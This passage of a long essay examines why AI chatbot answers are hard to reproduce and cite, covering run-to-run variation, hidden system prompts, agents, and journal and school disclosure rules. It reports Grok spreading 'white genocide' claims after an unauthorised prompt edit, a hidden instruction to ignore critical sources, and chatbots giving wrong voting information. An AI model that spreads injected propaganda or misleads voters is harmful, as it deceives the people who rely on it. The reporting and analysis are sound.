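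Turning down the models' reasoning did not help either. Eight of the fourteen commercial services that Suzuki tested allowed this, and in seven of them the label changed on more prompts as a result. For GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's API, the number of prompts on which the label changed rose from 14 to 42 of 70.

### Rerunning published studies

Researchers who publish results from commercial models have more reason than most people to keep careful records. In their October 2025 study, Angermeir and colleagues tested how well they do this, starting with 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. The team could rerun only five of 18 promising papers and fully reproduced none.

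Most of the failures had causes other than randomness. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, and another 15 supplied materials too incomplete to repair. Eight didn't name a specific model and wrote only "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Fifty described their prompts, but only 29 gave the temperature. Among the 18 that looked promising, the team found missing scripts, errors in the code and no record of which versions of supporting software to install. At least four depended on models that OpenAI had retired, which was the only common cause of failure specific to commercial AI. About half of the papers with an Association for Computing Machinery badge certifying that their materials were reusable failed to meet the badge's requirements a year later.

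For the five studies that ran, the team repeated the experiments up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500. They then checked whether each published figure fell within the range that covered the middle 95% of their own results. One or two figures from each study show how differently they turned out:

| What the study measured | Published | Middle 95% of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Successful translations of Python programs (%) | 79.9 | 45.6 to 55.3 |
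| Quality score for summaries of Java code | 16.96 | 18.95 to 19.63 |
| Correct text-search patterns at the first attempt (%) | 11.8 | 7.5 to 9.2 |
| Precision in finding security flaws (%) | 75.2 | 53.1 to 81.5 |
| Accuracy in the same test (%) | 51.8 | 50.3 to 53.8 |
| Score for parsing one set of system logs | 0.953 | 0.952 to 0.953 |

In 15 reruns of the Python test, the best success rate was 56%, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap from the published 79.9%. A single run couldn't have ruled out chance. The original paper had said "GPT-4" without giving a version, so the team had to guess which one to use. A different snapshot is an obvious possible cause of the gap, though the study can't prove it.

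The published precision figure of 75.2% counts as reproduced, but individual reruns ranged from 50% to 82%, so many other figures would have passed too. Angermeir and colleagues advise treating that result with caution. In the log-parsing study, by contrast, some published figures fell outside the range of the reruns, but by less than a hundredth. I would trust that study's conclusion more than the "reproduced" precision figure.

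### The same words or the same conclusion

The two Feynman openings, "Queens, New York" and "New York City", are both true, because Queens is part of the city. A reader checking where Feynman was born would count the runs as agreeing, while a program comparing them character by character would not. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates three standards that people often confuse. Bitwise determinism means identical output every time. Distributional reproducibility means the different answers recur in about the same proportions. Semantic stability means the meaning or result stays the same even if the wording changes.

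Suzuki found that answers from Claude Opus 5.5 often met the last standard but failed the first. In five runs on one day through Anthropic's API, the full text of the answer varied on all 70 prompts, but the label changed on only 11. The passages the model cited as evidence changed on 23 prompts, including 13 where the label stayed the same, so an auditor who wanted to know why a device had passed would have received different reasons on different runs.

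Sometimes the conclusion changes too. In five runs of one prompt, the model had to judge whether a manufacturer had tested at least two meters, with at least 10 measurements per glucose level on each. It answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once, and "Cannot determine" three times. The first two answers cited different studies in the same document. Someone who ran the prompt once and cited the model and the date could have reported any of the three answers.

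### Repeating the run and reporting the spread

The usual remedy is to run the same prompt many times and report all the results, along with their average and spread. Yuan and colleagues recommend this when there is enough computing power. In BF16, the accuracy of their least stable model varied by about 9 percentage points across hardware set-ups when they ran it once with greedy decoding. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 made individual answers more random, but when they averaged 16 sampled runs, the variation between set-ups fell to 1.7 points, and with 64 runs it fell to 0.4. The comparison isn't exact, because the sampled tests covered fewer set-ups.

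A few matching runs are weak evidence that a model will keep giving the same answer. If an answer has a 45% chance of changing on each run, five runs will still all give the usual answer about 5% of the time. Suzuki therefore warns that, at the usual 95% confidence level, five matching runs rule out only a chance of change above 45%. Ruling out a chance above 5% would take 59 matching runs.

The author also has to report every run. Someone who asks ChatGPT the same question six times and quotes the answer she likes best can truthfully cite "OpenAI, ChatGPT, 20 October 2026", and the reader cannot know about the other five. A reader who tries the prompt once and gets a different answer has not shown that the author made the quotation up, because only the saved output can show what the system wrote on that occasion.

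Measuring variation can also be useful. A model that gives the same answer 98 times in 100 is quite different from one whose answers split 55 to 45, but a single answer would not show the difference. Joshi and colleagues argue that forcing a model to give one fixed answer hides both its abilities and its dangers. A single test will probably miss a harmful reply that appears in 1% of runs, but 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of catching it. Variation can improve answers as well, since taking a vote among several sampled solutions raises scores on mathematics problems.

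This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy answer, but a weaker one against deterministic arithmetic. A laboratory could fix the order of its additions and sample 1,000 answers with 1,000 different seeds, which would show how much the answers vary and still let it regenerate any one of them exactly.

Averages are also of limited use when a decision depends on one answer. A study of how often a model misjudges device documents can report a rate with a margin of error, but an expert deciding whether one glucose meter meets a requirement reads a single assessment, and the record has to show what it contained. Suzuki argues for exact repeatability in such cases, because an auditor could then regenerate what the expert saw. Repeated runs are still useful without it. If five runs give three different answers, the expert knows to read the document before relying on any of them.

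## What shapes an answer that the user cannot see?

Rerunning a prompt makes sense only with the whole prompt. Programmers who use an API write most of the model's input, but someone who types into a chat app supplies only part of it. The provider puts its own instructions first, and the app may add notes about the user or text from web pages. Other software can then block or change the answer before it reaches the screen.

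### One question, from typing to answer

Suppose a voter in Arizona opens the Claude app in October 2026, chooses Claude Opus 5 and types "Can I still register to vote?" The question doesn't include the date, the state or the rules, so the model needs to get all three from somewhere else to give a useful answer.

The model gets the current date from its system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page that gives the prompt in English, runs to several thousand words for each version. The prompt has a placeholder near the end for the current date and time, so the model's input changes between conversations even if the user types the same words. Anthropic also tells the model there that its reliable knowledge ends in May 2026 and that it should send people to web search for anything that may have changed.

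The state may come from personalisation. Claude's users can write standing preferences, choose a writing style, and let the app search their past chats or build a memory from them. If the voter once mentioned living in Phoenix, the model may receive that detail and answer for Arizona. A neighbour with a new account could type the same question and get a general answer. Users can copy the preferences they wrote, but they may not know which remembered details went into a particular answer.

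Anthropic can also attach reminder text to the voter's message when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) flags something, or when another condition applies, such as a very long conversation. The published prompt lists six of these reminders but doesn't give their wording. A safety check can also send a question to a different model from the one the user chose.

The voting rules will probably come from the web. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, lists 23 tools available to Claude in the chat app, including web search, a search of past conversations, and feeds of weather and sports data. Claude doesn't always search the web. When Anthropic tested more than 600 questions about the midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%.

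Before it answers, the model may write a long passage of reasoning that the user sees only in part or not at all. Filters may then check the answer. Michaelov and colleagues note that these filters can alter the output significantly and that providers generally don't document them.

| What shapes the answer | Can the user record it? | Can the provider record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typed words and attached files | Yes | Yes |
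| Preferences and style | Yes, by copying the settings | Yes |
| System prompt | Only if the provider publishes that version | Yes |
| Memory and past chats | In part | Yes |
| Reminders attached to the message | No | Yes |
| Web pages and tool results | The links, and any copies made at the time | Yes, as the model received them |
| Hidden reasoning | Only what the app displays | Yes |
| Filters and changes of model | Only if the app shows a notice | Yes |
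| Other people's requests in the same batch | No | In principle, but probably nobody does |

The provider could record almost everything that shapes an answer, but the user could record less than half of it. Some of this information is also easy to lose permanently. If a county edits its election page the next morning and nobody saved the old text, neither the voter nor a later reader can recover what the model read.

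### How much a few words can change

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got an explanation of the supposed genocide. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

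A citation of "Grok, 14 May 2025" could refer to replies from before, during or after the change. A researcher who quoted the Scherzer reply as a sign of what the model had learned in training would have been wrong. Outsiders had no official account of the cause until xAI published its explanation late the next day.

Instructions less blunt than Grok's also affect answers. Michaelov and colleagues cite eight studies from 2023 to 2025 to support their statement that language models are "extremely sensitive to even small differences in their prompts". One such small difference, an instruction to keep answers short, made Claude Code's programming worse in April 2026.

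Sometimes a provider uses the system prompt to correct a model's behavior. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the models had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this by updating the system prompt of its chat app. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, such updates don't apply to the API. A programmer who tests the same model through the API without similar instructions may therefore still see the problem.

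Anthropic's prompts for Opus 5 show how an answer could change while the model stays the same. The version of 24 July 2026 has no section on medicine doses. By 30 October, Anthropic had added a rule for when someone who isn't a health professional asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child. If Claude can't find the product's label through web search, it should give no dose from memory and refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. A parent who got a dose in August might get only a referral in November, and could correctly cite Claude Opus 5 for both answers.

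The wording of a system prompt can also turn up in the answer. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Anthropic had given Claude Fable 5.1 an example of how to refuse to draw a copyrighted character. In the example, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the parent's request word for word, which made a close match likely, and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. Someone who hadn't read the system prompt would have thought the axolotl originated with the model.

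### What providers publish

Anthropic publishes more about its system prompts than most AI companies do. It has a page for each model with dated versions of the system prompt, and Willison keeps a public archive that makes them easy to compare. A reader who sees "Claude Opus 5, 20 October 2026" can look up the prompt of 24 July, the latest version published by then.

However, the author's chat may not have used that prompt. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use other, unpublished versions. Answering the Arizona voter's question nearly always requires a search, so that chat would probably use a prompt that outsiders can't read.

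Willison found another omission when he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt didn't mention. Its reply described extra blocks of instructions that follow the core prompt, covering memory, past chats, web search, citations and file creation. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a published text, though it fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its tool for office work.

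xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after the incident in May 2025. According to IT-Online, it said it was putting them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process, and that the company promised stricter checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

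Fortune (2025) reported an earlier incident in which users of X could inspect Grok's prompt. In February 2025, they noticed that it contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation. Because the prompt was readable, outsiders could find the cause themselves and quote the exact words.

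In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues wrote that the overwhelming majority of closed models available through chat interfaces had hidden and undocumented system prompts. Claude is the only exception they name, so someone reading a citation of ChatGPT or Gemini is unlikely to find an official copy of the system instructions that shaped the answer.

### The credit assignment problem

Michaelov and colleagues use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of separating a model's contribution from that of the service around it. If ChatGPT correctly multiplies 83 by 97, the model may have produced the answer itself or passed the numbers to a calculator. One study they cite found that a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than its model did alone.

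When answers change, someone outside a closed service may also be unable to tell whether the cause was a new model, a new prompt or fresh search results. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Sarah Cen and colleagues tracked how chatbots described the candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that after Kamala Harris took over the Democratic campaign from Joe Biden, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers cautioned that the news hadn't necessarily caused the shifts.

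Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable remedy at present for closed services. A provider could offer the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let users configure everything around it. Today's APIs let developers write their own system prompts, but the provider's filters may still apply. Users can run a model entirely on its own only if its weights are open.

If versions were stable, researchers could instead test the service as a whole, but Michaelov and colleagues note that this wouldn't explain why one service does better than another. For many readers of an AI citation, a test of the whole service would be enough. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot has little reason to care whether the model or the search tool was at fault. But the citation then has to say which service the author used and how, because the model's name identifies only one part of the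 service.

### What did the voting test measure?

A dispute over voting advice in autumn 2026 centred on the unseen factors that shape an AI system's answer. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The testers asked common questions worded exactly as they appeared in Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers on how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Across all the services, 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

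After a nonprofit tested Claude, Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface.

The label "Claude, October 2026" can't settle the matter, because it covers too many systems:

- Anthropic's prompt of 30 October lists five publicly available Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1.
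- The API doesn't include the system prompt that the chat app uses.
- Without web search, Opus 5 has no reliable knowledge of anything after May 2026, including late changes to voting rules.
- The published prompt for Opus 5 changed on 30 October, when Anthropic added instructions to treat all politicians and parties alike. Guidance on helping people decide how to vote followed on 9 November, six days after the election.

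The web results weaken Anthropic's objection considerably. If Claude made similar mistakes in the app, with all its safeguards active, those safeguards weren't preventing them. But a reader would need separate error rates for each interface, with the model and search setting recorded for every answer, to judge how similar the mistakes were.

Meta had made the same kind of objection in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes a spokesman who complained that the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, while the public would use Meta AI, a product that mostly directed people to official sources. Meta's model and product had different names, whereas "Claude" can mean the app, the API or any of the models.

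Judging by Gardner's figures, the services also seem to have changed how they searched during the study. Social media accounted for 6% of the sources cited over the whole period and campaign websites for 4.6%, but in October the answers cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. The language of the question also mattered. When the testers asked in Spanish about voting, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

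### Agents

An agent is a program in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, choosing tools and acting on the results. Each step can add text that the user never sees, and an agent that runs for hours may read dozens of web pages. An agent may also use more than one model. Claude Code's `opusplan` mode switches between two, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform* release notes describe an "advisor tool" that calls a second model while the first is working. A programmer who reports only the model named in the original request would omit the second model.

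The agent's instructions can change a lot while its name stays the same. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt after finding that the Fable 5 generation of models worked better with fewer instructions. Since Anthropic doesn't publish that prompt, a reader who sees "Claude Code" in an acknowledgement can't compare the two versions.

Willison's archive of system prompts shows how hard it can be to credit AI-written text to a single model. Claude Fable 5.1 built the system, including all of its automation code. Once a day, the system checks for changes to Anthropic's prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna summarises any it finds, following instructions that Fable 5.1 wrote. Willison chose Luna partly because he didn't trust Claude to summarise its own prompts. Citing one of these summaries as "GPT-5.6 Luna, September 2026" would leave out Fable 5.1, whose instructions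 determined what the summary should cover.

In this case a reader can find out, because Willison published both the instructions for Luna and a transcript of the building work. People who use agents to write code can often keep a detailed log like this, which may show far more than a saved chat. Willison's transcript still leaves out whatever instructions Anthropic placed before his first message.

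## What do journals, citation styles and schools require writers to record?

Most rules on AI use require writers to name the tool and say what they used it for. Some also require the version or the date, and a few require the prompts. None of the rules below requires the system prompt or the remembered details that also shape an answer, and most writers couldn't supply those. The rules don't consistently require more detail when the stakes are higher. A British pupil who uses ChatGPT in A-level coursework has to hand in a copy of the questions and answers, while a scientist who uses it to draft a paper for an Elsevier journal only has to name it and give the reason for using it.

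### Journals and publishers

Many medical journals adopt the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January 2026 the committee expanded its guidance on AI into a new section (ICMJE, 2026). According to Journal Metrics, a website that explains such changes to authors, the committee now wants authors to name the tool and its version or model, state its purpose, and confirm that humans checked the content and take responsibility for it. Authors should disclose help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with data or analysis in the methods section. A mention in the cover letter isn't enough. Failing to disclose AI use can count as misconduct.

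Journals that follow the committee ask for different things. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, adapted from the committee's text, tells authors to describe, in both the cover letter and the paper, how they used AI. USACH's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a policy from the University of Santiago in Chile, cites the committee but asks for a chatbot's name, version, model and origin.

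PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, opens with nearly the same wording as Longwoods but goes much further. Authors who used AI for analysis, for reporting results or for writing code must say so in both the abstract and the methods section. For research results, they should give the full prompt, the time and date of the query, the tool and its version. This list covers most of what a reader would need to send the same question again, but it doesn't include the AI's answer. A reader could therefore compare the new answer with the original only if the author had chosen to publish it.

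General scientific publishers also differ in how much detail they require. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, said in February 2023 that authors should disclose which tool they used and how, in the methods section or a similar section. *Science* prohibited AI-generated text in January 2023. When it relaxed that rule in November, it asked for the tool, its version and the full prompt. *Nature* told authors to document their use of language models in the methods section, but exempted "AI assisted copy editing", meaning changes to the style, grammar and readability of human-written text.

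Elsevier's standard declaration has blanks for the tool and the reason for using it, and includes a statement that the author reviewed the content and takes full responsibility for it. Authors don't have to declare basic checks of spelling and grammar. *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (2026) uses this wording to report that Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the English text from claims the author had decided on in Japanese, and wrote and ran the analysis scripts. This is more detail than the form requires, and it shows readers who decided what. However, it omits the date and whether the author used the Claude app, Claude Code or the API.

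When AI is part of the research itself, such as in interpreting medical images, Elsevier requires authors to describe its use reproducibly in the methods section, including the version and manufacturer. Tiffany Leung of JMIR Publications, which publishes medical journals, wants authors to report AI tools in general as rigorously as any other research instrument (*Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, 2026).

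Authors often keep much better records of the models they study than of the models that help them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, lists the exact identifier, reasoning settings and query dates of every model it tested. It gives only a product name, Claude Code, for the coding assistant that wrote the test software, ran experiments, helped interpret the results, drafted text and audited the paper's claims. The omission matters less here because the authors released their code and saved measurements, so a reader can regenerate every table and figure without calling a model.

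Oxford University Press updated its guidelines in September 2026. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) says that book and journal authors should be open about "any significant use" of AI tools. The publisher had surveyed more than 2,600 researchers, and 74% were unclear about what they should disclose. One respondent tried to make any AI use undetectable for that reason. Authors must still decide what counts as "significant", so the update may not help these researchers much unless the guidelines also give examples.

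The preprint server arXiv has used the same word since January 2023, when it told authors to report significant use of AI text generators in line with the standards of their field. In September 2026, Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, requested AI statements for 152 new arXiv papers by writing to their authors. An arXiv editor replied, promising to look further into whether papers contained them. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) also reports that Springer will make such statements obligatory for all new submissions by the end of the year. The report is credible because Springer told the editorial board of a journal De Bie serves, but it doesn't specify what the statements will have to contain.

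### Conferences

Research on AI appears mostly at conferences, which have their own rules. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, requires a section on AI use in every paper and doesn't count it towards the page limit. A sample statement in its template shows the expected detail, but authors may write as much as they like. The organisers hope to learn from these statements how AI is changing research. If a paper contains a substantial falsehood or plagiarised text generated by a model, the organisers hold its authors responsible and may reject it without review.

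Two papers from October 2026 show how much sections headed "AI use statement" vary. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) names the products, Claude and Claude Code, and the models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. It then describes the work task by task, stating, for example, that the authors proposed the definitions and theorems themselves and used AI to look for gaps in the argument.

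*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports only that the authors used "generative AI tools to polish writing". It names no tool but lists eleven things they did not use AI for. It later states that they tested all AI-assisted code before using it, which makes it unclear whether any of the code was AI-assisted. The sentence may be left over from standard wording, which makes this sort of mistake easy.

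NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors whether their paper describes any use of language models that is an "important, original, or non-standard component" of the core methods. Authors needn't declare use for writing, editing or formatting alone. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), which models a type of fusion device, answered "No" and explained that the researchers had used Claude Code to help implement the system, but had made every development decision themselves and checked the code. They may have meant "N/A", a separate answer for papers whose core methods don't depend on language models in this way. Anyone who counted the answers without reading the explanations would miss that AI had helped write the software.

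In theoretical computer science, ITCS has a policy similar to that of two other leading conferences, STOC and FOCS, and asks authors to disclose "substantive use" of AI. STOC's 2027 template has blanks for the tool, a brief description of its use and the sections it materially affected, but not for the version, the date or the prompts.

*Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, also requires a disclosure unrelated to reproducing the work. Authors who give copyrighted works to a language model must get the owners' explicit permission and disclose it in the acknowledgements.

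### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have tried to agree on a common standard. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a conference of around 60 people in the Netherlands in September 2025, and a working group published it in June 2026. It asks mathematicians to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers. The section should cover language models and older software such as proof assistants, which check proofs written in a formal language.

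The declaration gives several reasons. AI can produce arguments that look like proofs but aren't, and disclosure makes reviewers' work easier. Models often fail to credit the human work they draw on, so authors must make an extra effort to find and cite it. The declaration also treats independent verification as a basic value of mathematics and holds that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument.

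It doesn't specify which items the disclosure should contain, because its authors expect the form to evolve. De Bie says authors who used AI for the mathematics should state which models they used, for which theorem or lemma, and whether for exploring, proving or reviewing. De Bie also says authors who used no AI should state that. CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, a 2026 add-on for the typesetting system that most mathematicians use, can attach a disclosure to an individual lemma or theorem, as a footnote or in a list at the end.

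*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) comes close to De Bie's standard. Two of its authors used ChatGPT 5.4, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 to suggest proof strategies, another used Claude Fable 5 to check the proofs, and a fourth used no language models. The whole statement fits in one paragraph, so providing this much detail isn't much of a burden.

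### Citation styles

In April 2023, when ChatGPT users couldn't yet create public links to their chats, McAdoo wrote the American Psychological Association's (APA's) first advice on citing ChatGPT. His reference gave OpenAI as the author, 2023 as the date, "ChatGPT (Mar 14 version)" as the title and the general address of the ChatGPT website. The version came from a label that ChatGPT displayed at the time, which dated the product but didn't identify a snapshot of the model. McAdoo suggested that writers describe the prompt in their text and said they could put long answers in an appendix.

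OpenAI introduced shared links the following month, which let other people read a conversation up to the point when the user created the link. In September 2025 the APA published a format for citing such chats, with the company as author, the full date, the title of the chat, a description such as "Generative AI chat", the name of the tool or model, and the link. The reference now points to a conversation and gives the day of the chat, whereas in 2023 it pointed to a piece of software and gave the year of the version.

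If a student cites a chat about memory in this way, her teacher can open the link and see what she asked, which makes the essay much easier to trace. The page doesn't show the system prompt or the exact model snapshot, and the student can delete the link after she gets her grade. If the tool has no such links, or the chat contains private information, she can only cite the tool as a whole, much as in 2023.

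From the start, the Modern Language Association (MLA) used a description of the prompt as the title of the reference. Its 2023 format lists no author, and the title is followed by the tool, its version, the company, the date and a web address. This works well for one question and one answer, but a single title can't cover a chat with 40 prompts, so a link is far more useful there. The MLA also asks writers to acknowledge uses that leave nothing to quote, such as editing or translation.

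Chicago's first examples of AI citations, also from 2023, gave the tool, the company and the date. Writers could put the prompt in the note if they hadn't quoted it in the text. Chicago also asked writers to say if they had edited the AI's words, which a reader can't tell from a version number.

| Format | What the reference identifies | Version | Date | Where the reader finds the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
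| APA, 2023 | The ChatGPT service | The label that ChatGPT displayed | Year | In the text or an appendix, if the writer includes it |
| APA, 2025 | One chat | Name of the tool or model | Day | In the linked chat |
| MLA, 2023 | One prompt and its answer | As specific as possible | Day | In the reference |
| Chicago, 2023 | One answer | None in the examples | Day | In the text or the note |

### Schools and universities

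The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) sets common rules for the main exam boards in the United Kingdom. Pupils who use an AI tool as a source in coursework must name it and should give the date on which it generated the content. JCQ's example is "ChatGPT 3.5" with a web address and a day in January 2024, which includes a version although the rule doesn't require one. Pupils must also keep a hard-to-edit copy of their questions and the answers, such as a screenshot, and submit it with a short explanation of how they used the AI content.

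JCQ asks for a copy of the chatbot's output so that teachers can confirm that the coursework is the pupil's own. A teacher can compare the essay with that output without running the prompt again, so a screenshot is more useful than a model snapshot identifier. The weakness is that the pupil decides which screenshots to hand in.

The International Baccalaureate, which runs a diploma taught in schools around the world, also allows AI but requires students to cite it in the text and the bibliography. Its guidance asks for the prompt and the date the tool generated the text. Students who copy or paraphrase AI text without crediting it risk a finding of academic misconduct.

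At universities, the rule may depend on the individual teacher. In *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026), Manuel Rivera, a mathematician at Purdue University, requires his PhD students to tell him whether and how they use AI in their studies and research. He doesn't ask for a version or a date. He worries that students who avoid confusion and dead ends won't develop the judgement they need to evaluate a model's output. A supervisor who meets his students regularly can ask follow-up questions, so he needs a standard form less than an examiner who never meets the pupil does.

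Stephen Turner, who teaches at the University of Virginia, requires his students to disclose AI use because he wants to know what they practised themselves. In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) reports that after reading many disclosures he is "increasingly unsure" how much he can learn from them. Even an accurate disclosure doesn't show whether the student learned anything.

The rules that specify particular items compare as follows:

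| Rule | Tool | Version | Date | Prompts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, for help with writing | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| STOC 2027 template | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| USACH | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Science*, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PJOHNS, for research results | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the time | Yes | No |
| International Baccalaureate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only what the student quotes or paraphrases |
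| JCQ | Yes | Only in its example | Yes | Yes, as a copy | Yes, as a copy |

### How much detail should authors give?

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems, and the published records of how they did it were very uneven. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, describes three cases:

- In May, a model from OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company released a document of the model's reasoning, but not the exact version, the prompt or any harness (software that guides a model through a task).
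- In July, OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, together with the whole two-page prompt. It didn't reveal the version of the model.
- Later that month, a short counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared on social media without any explanation.

Other mathematicians could check all three results without knowing which model had found them. Boldt argues that authors should still explain how they discovered a result, as well as the mathematics itself. If nobody publishes prompts, good prompting could become a secret skill, like solving cubic equations in the sixteenth century, when mathematicians hid the method from one another. The cycle double cover prompt told several agents to try different approaches in parallel and others to check their work for errors. Mathematicians working on other problems can copy that method.

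Boldt therefore wants authors to publish the version, the prompts and the harness, none of which existing norms such as the Leiden Declaration require. He concedes that a second run may give a different result, but points out that chemists describe their equipment in detail, knowing that chance still plays a part. He expects some authors to call the requirement unfair, since other mathematicians don't have to document how they found their proofs. He answers that authors who rely on AI do much less of the work, so they can reasonably accept a higher burden of proof.

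Sophie Huiberts, who works on mathematical optimisation, asks for still more in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*. She argues that "GPT-6 pro was used to prove Lemma 1, 2, and 3" distributes credit but doesn't describe a method. She makes the same complaint about STOC's template, which has the heading "AI methodology" but asks for no methods. She would like a full section reporting which models the author tried, how often each found the key idea, what hints the author gave, how many tokens the work took and what it cost, along with all the raw transcripts.

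Her best argument is that some of this information soon becomes impossible to collect. Once a proof is public, later models may learn it in training, and any model could find it on the web, even the original snapshot if the provider still offers it. Nobody can then measure how often a model would have found the idea without help, so the author has to record the failed attempts as they happen.

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues for mandatory detail because of what he saw as a reviewer for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one good scores after reading its polished first pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Another came from a team that admitted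 they had never read it. They were testing whether AI-written work could get past human reviewers, and planned to train their system on the reviewers' comments.

The SODA conference required authors to disclose AI use. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) found the rule so vague that it was "effectively useless", because authors who broke it were rarely penalized and few of those who were honest wrote enough to be helpful. A more detailed rule would probably improve the honest statements, but it would do little about people who don't read their own papers unless the conference also punished false or missing disclosures. Kretschmer doesn't claim that disclosure would solve everything. His own essay names GPT-5.6 Sol and lists what he used it for, including finding words he could remember only by their definitions.

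Turner thinks enforcement is impossible. Software that detects AI text can't tell whether someone asked a model for an argument and then wrote every sentence themselves, so honest authors have to explain themselves while dishonest ones can leave the disclosure box empty. He also sees no obvious line between fixing a typo, shortening a sentence, reorganising an argument and generating a whole discussion section. He expects today's declarations to eventually look as odd as a 1990s declaration of spellchecking would look now, and he worries that disclosure makes readers suspicious of good work.

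At least one major journal has acted on such doubts. Turner reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* doesn't require AI disclosures, although authors must still describe in the methods section any AI they used to conduct the research. The journal therefore still requires the information that affects whether someone can repeat a study. Turner's objections are strongest against a general disclosure that "AI helped with this paper" and much weaker against Huiberts's list, which would be useful even if every mathematician used AI every day.

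### Authors who won't name the model

Some of the mathematicians who replied to De Bie refused to say which model they had used. One referred him to a long footnote in another preprint, but De Bie's essay doesn't explain the footnote's argument. The Leiden Declaration suggests one possible motive, though it doesn't recommend withholding names. It complains that technology companies use mathematical results to advertise their products, and that people misread success on one problem as a measure of general reasoning. An author who shares these concerns may not want to give a company publicity in the acknowledgements. Others may feel that the validity of a proof doesn't depend on what helped to produce it.

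A statement can be informative without identifying the exact model. *The I3322 quantum value is attained spatially but not in finite dimension* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of quantum physics, mentions only "multiple model families" used throughout the work, but it explains that separate sessions were told to refute the proof and that a proof assistant checked certain lemmas but not the whole argument. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) names Claude without a version. It states that the model produced the ideas, proofs and checking code while the author chose the problems and ran the computations, and it lists the model's errors. Someone deciding which steps to check most carefully would learn more from either statement than from an exact snapshot identifier.

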